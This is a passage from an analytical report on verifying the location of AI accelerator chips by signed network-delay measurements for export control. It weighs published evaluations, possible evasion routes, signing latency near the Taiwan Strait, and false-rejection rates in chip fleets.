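Fewer than 500 landmarks could be enough for the anti-smuggling check, because data centres cluster in a limited number of places and a verifier could put landmarks beside them. How close a landmark must be to a data centre depends on how far the data centre is from the border. Central Seoul is about 40 km from North Korea, so a landmark there could rule out North Korea only with an RTT below about 0.4 ms. The implementation plan identifies South Korea and Taiwan as needing especially dense coverage, and suggests supplementing delay measurements with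 authenticated satellite signals near borders. An owner whose data centre is far from any landmark would have to move its chips, pay for a new landmark or accept repeated false rejections.

### Supporters and sceptics

The most recent assessment is Avellar and Grunewald's review of near-term verification methods, which IAPS published in August 2026 and which appeared as a paper in September. They rate the effectiveness of three methods as high: delay-based location, on-site inspections, and requests that owners return randomly chosen chips. They rate remote video inspections as medium and checks of export documents as low. Of the three highly rated methods, they class only delay-based location as not invasive.

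They describe the method as new to export control and do not claim it is impossible to evade. They list slowed replies, faster private links and compromised landmarks as weaknesses, and recommend using delay as a continuous first check that triggers a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. The rating is a judgement, and they give no measured rates of false acceptance or false rejection for the method. Grunewald works at IAPS, so the review is not an independent assessment of IAPS's proposal.

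Supporters also argue that the check reveals very little. Burga told AI Frontiers that it would show neither what a customer was doing with a chip nor exactly where the chip was. In response to fears of remote shutdown, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, forbids kill switches. However, the passage it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

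Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, expected the chips to need only modest changes because Nvidia's documents indicate that the necessary secret key is already on the chip. But the key also has to stay secret. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design the chip's security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which a smuggler has.

AI Frontiers suggests that if an owner slowed a chip's replies, the chip's estimated region would be suspiciously broad, which could alert regulators. This reasoning is sound if regulators follow up every such case. But many machines whose replies have not been deliberately slowed also have broad regions, so false alarms would be common unless landmarks were close to the chips.

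Industry opposition has focused on cost and trust. Transformer reports that two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, asked Congress in July 2025 for a review of technical feasibility before it imposed what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. Nvidia fears that any tracking will make foreign customers distrust its chips. If those customers switched to Chinese suppliers, the United States would lose the sales and the ability to check where the chips are. The evasion tests cannot settle this objection, because it would apply even if location checks worked perfectly.

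Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objects in the same article that location checks make sense only while the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips. He doubts that it will want to for much longer.

Some engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* are also cautious, though about somewhat different designs. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-technology company, describes a chip that times its own distance to well-known servers. An owner could make the chip appear to be near those servers by setting up imitations in a private data centre. Best proposes authenticating the servers. The problem does not arise in the same form when trusted landmarks do the timing, because an imitation landmark cannot produce a record that the verifier would accept.

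Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, warns that real-time tracking would be expensive and easy to defeat. His examples mainly involve devices that find their own position from nearby radio signals, an approach that IAPS also rejected. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida suggests instead that neighbouring systems regularly contact each other to detect when one is missing. This could reveal that someone had removed one machine from a data centre, but not that someone had moved all of them together.

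### What Alpay and Alpay measured

Most of these judgements rest on measurements of ordinary computers. In a June 2026 preprint, Alpay and Alpay reported delay measurements on rented GPUs, the accelerators most AI developers use. They assumed a customer who can run programs on the GPU but cannot see the hardware or obtain a signed statement from its maker. The provider is the potential adversary and might supply a cheaper GPU or misstate where it is.

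Each of the three published location runs used the speed of light in fibre, with no calibration, to draw disks, then checked whether the claimed site and each site on a list of false ones lay inside every disk.

| | First run | B200 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks that gave a measurement | 30 | 169 | 167 |
| Radius of the tightest disk | 3,168 km | 79 km | 298 km |
| Reported distance from the claimed site | none | 44 km | 270 km |
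| False sites rejected | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The first run appears to have timed messages from the rented machine to 48 established landmarks, 30 of which gave results. A dishonest provider could interfere with this timing because it controls the machine. In the other two runs, volunteer-hosted RIPE Atlas devices around the world timed messages to the rented machine. This design is better for a sceptical customer because the provider does not control the clocks. RIPE Atlas also publishes the measurements, so anyone can recalculate the region.

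The improvement came mainly from having a landmark nearby. The V100's tightest disk had nearly four times the radius of the B200's, although the two runs had almost the same number of landmarks.

Alpay and Alpay do not precisely define the reported distances of 44 km and 270 km. Each is smaller than the radius of the tightest disk, so they are probably distances from the centre of the feasible region to the claimed site. The 44 km figure does not mean that the B200 must be within 44 km of that site. If the centre is 44 km from the site and the region extends up to 79 km from its centre, the machine could be as much as 123 km away.

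### How hard the GPU tests were

No provider tried to mislead the landmarks in any of the three runs, so the results show how tightly delay can bound a cooperative machine's location, but not how often dishonest providers would succeed.

The researchers also had no independent knowledge of where the GPUs were. They treated the provider's claimed site as the true one, so finding that site inside the region shows only that the claim is possible. This is still informative for the B200, because few places lie within 79 km of the nearest device, but not for the first run, where the region stretched from the claimed site in Sofia to Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away.

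The false sites were easy to reject. The first run's list includes Sydney, Buenos Aires, Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. The nearest rejected site was Mumbai, about 5,300 km from Sofia. Only Reykjavik was closer, and it was not rejected. No false site was as close to Sofia as Kaliningrad is to Gdańsk, or Fuzhou to Taipei. Alpay and Alpay report rejecting 9 of 11 false sites, but their table lists only ten, of which nine were rejected.

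For the same reason, the perfect scores in the later runs add little. A disk with a radius of 298 km excludes every city on another continent, so rejecting the 11 distant sites was almost inevitable once a nearby device responded. The disk radii are more useful because they show that the B200's disk would also have excluded a false site 200 km from the nearest device, while the V100's would not.

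Alpay and Alpay resolved the Reykjavik case with other evidence. The machine's traffic entered Cloudflare's network in Sofia, and a Bulgarian telecoms company had registered the machine's internet address. Relying on this evidence is reasonable if the provider is honest, but a dishonest provider could route its traffic through a machine in Sofia.

The location measurements also do not establish that the GPU was in the machine that answered. The rented B200 server did not respond to pings, so the devices timed messages to one of its open network ports. Whatever machine handled that port sent the replies, and the GPU did not sign them. Alpay and Alpay identify the GPU separately, using a fingerprint based on tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. They then combine the GPU data and the location data in one tamper-evident record, which shows that nobody altered either set afterwards,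 but not that the same machine produced both. They argue that the fingerprint would expose a relay, but they did not test one.

Timing the fingerprint would close the gap only if its duration were extremely predictable. Tee and Happel's fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. If the owner could finish it 1% faster than expected, the 29 ms saved would hide 2,900 km.

### Other trials on accelerators

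Avellar and Grunewald mention an earlier, rudimentary prototype of ping-based location on Nvidia's H100 chip. According to Transformer, a demonstration on H100s used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, as landmarks. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. Neither account gives the trial's accuracy or the distance between the chip and the servers.

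Nvidia has since built its own version. The Decoder, citing Reuters, describes it as optional software that measures the delay between a customer's chips and Nvidia's servers to infer which country the chips are in. Its expected accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based location services, which leaves a wide range of possible errors. Customers who choose to install the software are unlikely to be the ones hiding chips, so its results could overstate how well a compulsory check would work.

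### Landmarks in the wrong place

One of the 169 devices in the B200 run reported an RTT below 1 ms even though its registered position was far away. No signal could have covered that distance in time, so either the device was not where its host said it was or the measurement was faulty. Alpay and Alpay attributed it to a wrong registered position. They removed it by finding the largest set of disks that share an area and discarding any that conflicted.

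One in 169 is about 0.6%, lower than the 2% or more that Izhikevich and colleagues estimated for RIPE Atlas devices. The two figures are compatible, because the 2% counts errors over more than seven years and some hosts will have corrected theirs since. Both methods miss small errors.

Small errors are a problem for a chip check because the tightest disk often depends on one device. If the host of the B200's nearest device had moved that device 100 km without updating the record, the 79 km disk would be in the wrong place. It might still overlap all the others, in which case the search for conflicting disks would not remove it. The region would then exclude the chip's true position, and the verifier would see a precise result with no sign of the error. A second or third device close to the chip would make such an error much easier to notice.

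Cho and colleagues avoided volunteer devices for this reason and used only RIPE Atlas anchors, which run on better hardware with faster connections. This left them with fewer landmarks, especially in Africa and South America, where volunteer devices noticeably improve precision. They found calibration between anchors stayed stable over a day, with hourly RTTs at least 99.5% correlated, but routes on the wider internet can change within days. A verifier that relied on calibration would need to repeat it often, while one that used only the speed of light in fibre would just need to keep the landmarks' positions up to date.

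Renting landmarks from cloud companies reduces the risk that somebody moves them, but some uncertainty about their locations remains. Ye and colleagues allowed a margin of 50 to 300 km for the positions of their rented servers. Adding even the smallest margin would increase the radius of the B200's tightest disk from 79 km to 129 km.

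## What the evaluations imply for a signed delay check on an AI chip

The evasion tests of 2010 and 2017 used ordinary computers that did not sign their replies, and the 2026 GPU measurements involved no dishonest owner, so neither directly shows how well a delay check would work on a signing chip held by a smuggler. But each manipulation in the evasion tests relied on a particular weakness, and requiring the chip to sign a fresh challenge removes only some of those weaknesses.

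Suppose each landmark times the challenge with its own clock, and the chip passes if at least one landmark's disk does not touch the restricted country.

### Which manipulations still work

| Manipulation | Does it work against this check? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before replying | Yes, but it can only enlarge a disk | In the 2010 test, the median forging error was 671 km for an attacker that knew the calibration |
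| Replying early, or altering the time in a reply | No | Abdou and colleagues achieved a median error of 1,100 km, but only with replies that the target could predict or edit |
| Forging routes and router names | Only if the verifier uses route data | In the 2010 test, the median error was about 50 km |
| Using a faster link than the verifier assumes | Yes, unless the assumed speed is high enough | IAPS found no published measurement of the effect |
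| Tampering with the calibration | Only if the verifier uses calibration | O'Gara and colleagues describe the risk but did not measure it |
| Taking over landmarks | Yes | IAPS cites a shift of about 700 km by an attacker with a third of the landmarks |
| Relaying the challenge to a distant chip | No, because the relay adds delay | This follows from the limit on signal speed |
| Copying the key out of the chip | Yes | Tee and Happel consider it possible for someone with physical access |
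| Not replying | Only if the verifier excuses silence | Alpay and Alpay note that a host can cut the power or refuse to run the test |

A valid signature proves which chip replied only while the private key stays inside that chip.

The verifier can avoid several of these problems by ignoring routes, doing without calibration and assuming a high top speed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using route data and internet address records to further validate the delay measurements. This is safe if the data can only count against a chip. A route that seems to pass through Shanghai is a good reason to investigate, but a router name that contains "Singapore" should never shrink the disk where the chip could be, because the owner may have chosen the name.

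Landmarks need separate protection. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could interfere with a landmark's clock. If the measured RTT is 1 ms too short, the disk's radius shrinks by 100 km, and a chip could pass from the wrong side of a border. The verifier could require the chip to pass the check from two landmarks run by different operators, so an attacker would have to compromise both. Honest chips would then need a fast connection to both landmarks, so more of them would be wrongly rejected.

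### Why the verifier should not use the centre

The forging errors of 671 km and 1,100 km matter only to a verifier that acts on an estimated position, because one that acts on the distance bound has no estimate for an attacker to move.

Suppose a chip's owner declares that it is in Taiwan, and landmarks in Taipei and Kaohsiung each measure an RTT of 6 ms. Each RTT places the chip inside a disk of radius 600 km around the landmark. The two cities are about 300 km apart, and the disks overlap in a region centred halfway between them, in central Taiwan. A method that returns the centre would confirm the declaration, but only because both landmarks are in Taiwan. The overlap also contains Fuzhou, which is about 250 km from Taipei and 400 km from Kaohsiung, so a chip there could produce the same two readings as a chip in Taichung with a slow connection.

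If the verifier checked whether the declared place is inside the overlap, it would pass the chip in Fuzhou too. Part of the overlap is in the restricted country, so the verifier should not pass the chip.

If Taipei had measured 1.2 ms instead, its disk would have a radius of 120 km and exclude all of mainland China. One good measurement is enough to set that bound, so the slow reading from Kaohsiung would not change it, though that reading would still affect a calculated centre.

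### The largest RTT that excludes China

The largest RTT that can clear a chip is

maximum RTT = 2 × *D* / *v*,

where *D* is the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory and *v* is the assumed top speed.

The table applies this to four landmarks. The distances are approximate map distances, and the RTTs are rounded down.

| Landmark | Nearest part of Hainan or mainland China | Distance | Maximum RTT at the speed of light in fibre | Maximum RTT at the speed of light in a vacuum |
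|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Singapore | South coast of Hainan | 1,900 km | 19 ms | 12.6 ms |
| Tainan | Coast of Quanzhou | 230 km | 2.3 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Taipei | Pingtan | 165 km | 1.6 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Coast near Hsinchu | Pingtan | 130 km | 1.3 ms | 0.86 ms |

Singapore is an easy case. The distance to Hainan is closer to 1,970 km, so the rounded figure leaves a small margin. A chip in a Singapore data centre is at most a few tens of kilometres from the landmark, so a direct fibre path would take less than 0.5 ms and leave more than 18 ms for detours, equipment and signing. Even if the traffic went to Jakarta and back on its way to the landmark, the RTT would be about 18 ms and the chip could still pass.

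For the same reason, a pass does not confirm that the chip is in Singapore. A chip in Jakarta, about 900 km away, could also pass. The limit also depends on which territory the verifier wants to exclude. China occupies several reefs in the Spratly Islands, the nearest about 1,300 km from Singapore. A data centre there is unlikely, but to rule it out the verifier would have to lower the limit to 13 ms.

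Taiwan is much harder. The Taiwan Strait is narrowest between the coast near Hsinchu and Pingtan, an island in Fujian province connected to the mainland by a bridge. A chip in Hsinchu has at most 1.3 ms for everything except the signal's straight-line travel to an adjacent landmark.

Moving the landmark farther from China does not solve this. A landmark in Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast, is about 240 km from Pingtan, so its limit is 2.4 ms. But it is also about 110 km from Hsinchu, and the signal needs at least 1.1 ms to make that round trip in fibre, which again leaves about 1.3 ms for everything else. The spare time can never exceed 2 × *d* / *v*, where *d* is the chip's distance from the border, because the landmark's distance from the border is at most its distance from the chip plus *d*. Before the verifier chooses any landmarks, an owner can therefore work out the most spare time the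 check could allow.

The distance between the chip and the landmark still uses up some of this time. A chip in Tainan could not pass a check from a landmark in Hsinchu, over 200 km away, because the direct round trip alone would take more than 2 ms. Tainan would need its own landmark, where the limit would be longer, at 2.3 ms. On Kinmen, a Taiwan-governed island less than 10 km from the mainland, the limit would be below 0.1 ms, too short for the check to be practical.

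### How the assumed speed changes the answer

Light in hollow-core fibre travels through a gas-filled channel instead of solid glass, and radio signals travel through air. Both travel within about 1% of the speed of light in a vacuum, so the vacuum limits in the table apply to them too.

The verifier has to assume a speed at least as high as that of the fastest link the owner could use, rather than a typical internet speed. If the verifier used four ninths of the speed of light, which few of the paths measured by Katz-Bassett and colleagues exceeded, the limit at Hsinchu would rise to 1.9 ms. A chip on Pingtan with a straight fibre link to Hsinchu could answer in 1.3 ms and pass. Such a link need not be expensive for a smuggler with valuable chips. IAPS puts the price of leasing a strand of unused fibre at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad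 and Gdańsk.

The usual figure of 200 km per millisecond is slightly low, because light in common types of fibre travels at about 204 km per millisecond. Using that speed would lower the Hsinchu limit from 1.30 to 1.27 ms. The difference doesn't matter in Singapore, but a verifier working with margins of a few kilometres should use the higher figure.

In Singapore, the verifier can assume the speed of light in a vacuum and still reject almost no honest chips, since they should answer a local landmark in much less than 12.6 ms. IAPS expected this assumption to reject many honest chips, perhaps more than half, but its experiments used existing landmarks that were not necessarily close to the chips. With a landmark in the same city, the assumed speed matters only near a border.

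At Hsinchu, the result depends on the assumed signal speed for any RTT between 0.86 and 1.3 ms. A reply in this range excludes mainland China only if the owner has no radio or hollow-core link across the strait. Such a link would need a station in Taiwan, which the authorities there could look for, and IAPS notes that switching between fibre and radio or laser equipment adds delay. IAPS also suggests that internet exchanges, the facilities where networks connect, could help establish which path a message took. A verifier could accept replies below 0.86 ms without further checks and supplement replies in the ambiguous range with occasional inspections.

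### How long the chip takes to sign

Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the radius, or 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, and uses up time that an honest chip might need for a slow connection.

| Time to produce the reply | Radius added (fibre) | Time left for the network, Singapore | Time left for the network, Hsinchu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10 km | 18.9 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 18 ms | 0.3 ms |
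| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 9 ms | None |
| 31.7 ms (Intel processor, measured) | 3,170 km | None | None |
| 1,161 ms (Nvidia H200 and Intel processor, measured) | 116,100 km | None | None |

The H200 figure comes from *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI models on hardware that keeps data hidden from the server's operator. In remote attestation, a machine proves its identity and state to an outside party. *EnclaveX* reports that a protected virtual machine with an H200 completed this process in a mean of 1.161 seconds over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.031 seconds. Treating that mean as network delay would give a disk with a radius of 116,100 km, several times the radius needed to cover the whole Earth.

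Subtracting the mean would make the disks too small for about half of the replies, because the chip would take less time than the verifier had subtracted. The verifier can safely subtract only the chip's shortest possible reply time. Even then, a variation of one standard deviation, 31 ms, corresponds to more than 3,000 km.

*Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022) cites the Intel figure, which is the time an ordinary processor took to generate and sign an attestation report with an older Intel scheme. That time is much shorter than the H200 result but still too long for a delay check from Singapore to rule out Hainan.

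However, both figures include far more work than signing one number. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes attestation on Nvidia's GPUs. The GPU derives a private key from a secret built into its hardware and measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks the certificates for that key and whether they have been revoked. It then asks for a signed report of 64 records of the GPU's components and settings, and compares these with approved values.

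The verifier can complete the attestation first, then send a fresh number and time only the signature. None of these measurements isolates the signing step, so they do not show whether a current accelerator could pass at Hsinchu. The arithmetic is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* cites software that produced 8.71 million signatures per second on GPUs, although this is the combined rate of many parallel calculations, not the delay for a single one. That software also ran on the GPU's general-purpose cores, where the owner could probably copy a private key more easily than from the chip's security hardware.

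If signing takes several milliseconds, the chip and the landmark could agree on a temporary secret in advance. The chip would answer each number with a short code computed from the number and the secret, which is normally much faster than a signature. The chip could sign a record of the exchange afterwards, when time no longer matters. The temporary secret would need the same protection as the private key. If the server's main processor could read the secret, the owner could send it to an accomplice next to the landmark.

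The verifier might also subtract a fixed allowance for signing, which would help honest chips near a border. But Tee and Happel point out that an owner might speed up a calculation, for example by overclocking the chip. If the verifier subtracted 1 ms and the owner reduced the signing time to 0.4 ms, the disk's radius would be 60 km too small, nearly half the width of the strait.

Network delay alone could use up most of the time available to a chip in Hsinchu. Alpay and Alpay measured an RTT of 0.79 ms between a B200 and its nearest landmark, with no signing involved. With the same RTT, a chip in Hsinchu would have about 0.5 ms to sign if the verifier assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, and less than 0.1 ms if it assumed the speed of light in a vacuum.

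### Why silence cannot count as compliance

A chip can fail to reply for many innocent reasons. Its owner may have switched it off for maintenance, a firewall may block the landmark, or the landmark may be out of service. Some data centres deliberately keep machines off the internet, and O'Gara and colleagues ask how the check could work there. But the owner of a smuggled chip can also stop it replying by unplugging a cable. If the verifier treated a missing reply as a pass, evading the check would require no technical skill.

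Slow replies need the same rule, because the chip in the Fuzhou example needs no sophisticated forgery if the verifier accepts its claimed location despite a 6 ms reply.

A slow or missing reply does not prove smuggling either. The verifier should record the chip as unresolved and set a deadline for it to send one sufficiently fast reply. A pass only shows where the chip was at that moment, so the deadline also determines how long a smuggled chip could go unnoticed. With a monthly deadline, an owner could move a chip the day after it passed, and the verifier would have no reason to investigate for about a month. IAPS suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual response time, which might reveal a move sooner, although a change in the data centre's network would look similar.

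When a delay check can't establish where a chip is, its owner needs another way to prove the location. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials could ask owners to send selected chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They suggest this as a random check, but it could also be used when the delay check is inconclusive. Data centres already replace faulty chips regularly. In one study they cite, about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs needed physical replacement each year.

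Other proposals would build the consequences into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure enclosure that erases the private key if someone tampers with it. A processor inside the enclosure could also stop the chip from working unless it could verify that it was near trusted landmarks. IAPS discusses a milder version that would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner clarified the situation. The chip would need a reliable internal clock to measure the time since it last passed the location check.

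An automatic shutdown would penalize a smuggler whose chip doesn't answer the check. It would also cause an outage for an honest customer after every false rejection, so the false rejection rate would matter much more.

### False rejections in a fleet of 10,000 chips

If a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest chips, it will reject about 100 in a fleet of 10,000. Published error rates for other delay methods are often higher.

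| Test | Honest machines rejected | Equivalent in a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CPV, clients well inside the triangle | 2% | 200 |
| BFT-PoLoc, 450 landmarks, 1,000 km limit | 5% | 500 |
| Abdou and colleagues, region-size limit | 8% | 800 |
| BFT-PoLoc, 37 landmarks, 1,000 km limit | 15% | 1,500 |
| IAPS, distance bounds at the speed of light in a vacuum | Perhaps more than 50% | More than 5,000 |

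These methods tested different claims on ordinary machines, so none of the rates predicts how well a check would work on AI chips. A signed check in Singapore with a local landmark should do much better, and one in Hsinchu could do much worse.

False rejections also make it harder to find the smuggled chips. Suppose smugglers have moved 100 of the 10,000 chips to China and the check flags all of them. With a false-rejection rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest chips, so only about one flagged chip in six is in China. With a rate of 1%, about half of the flagged chips are in China. An inspector could work through either list, but an automatic shutdown would disable about as many honest customers' chips as smuggled ones at 1%, and about five times as many at 5%.

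Repeating the check can reduce this rate. If 1% of attempts fail because of momentary congestion and the attempts are independent, only about one chip in 10,000 will fail twice in a row. Extra attempts do not make it easier to cheat, because every valid signed reply sets a true upper limit on the chip's distance.

### Why chips at one site fail together

Repetition helps only with errors that change from one attempt to the next. Chips in the same building usually share an internet connection, a firewall and a route to the landmark. If that route is too slow, every chip on the site will fail the check, and will fail it again an hour later.

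A data centre in Hsinchu might reach its local landmark through an exchange in Taipei, about 60 km away. Each message would then travel about 120 km in each direction. The RTT would be at least 1.2 ms, leaving at most 0.1 ms of the 1.3 ms limit for equipment and signing. All of the site's chips would almost certainly fail, even if they were a short walk from the landmark. Connecting the landmark directly to the data centre's network would solve this.

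Shared causes also make false rejections cluster, which an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose the 10,000 chips are spread equally over ten sites, and each site has a 1% chance of failing in a given round. The average is still 100 false rejections per round, but about 90% of rounds have none and most of the others have 1,000. A trial in which no site failed would show no false rejections. For estimating the false-rejection rate, such a trial provides closer to ten independent observations than 10,000.

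A failed landmark would affect even more chips, because several sites may depend on it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could disable landmarks by flooding them with traffic. This would leave thousands of chips that have not been moved unresolved, making smuggled chips harder to spot, though it would not make any chip pass. A backup landmark on a separate network would make such an attack harder.

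The pattern of failures can help the verifier decide what to investigate. If 40 chips stop passing while the other 960 in the building still pass, a network fault is an unlikely cause, and the verifier should ask to see those 40. If all 1,000 fail at once, the cause may be a network fault, but the owner may also have moved them all to another country. The verifier therefore cannot excuse a failure just because it affects every chip. A single inspection or a better-placed landmark could settle all 1,000 cases.
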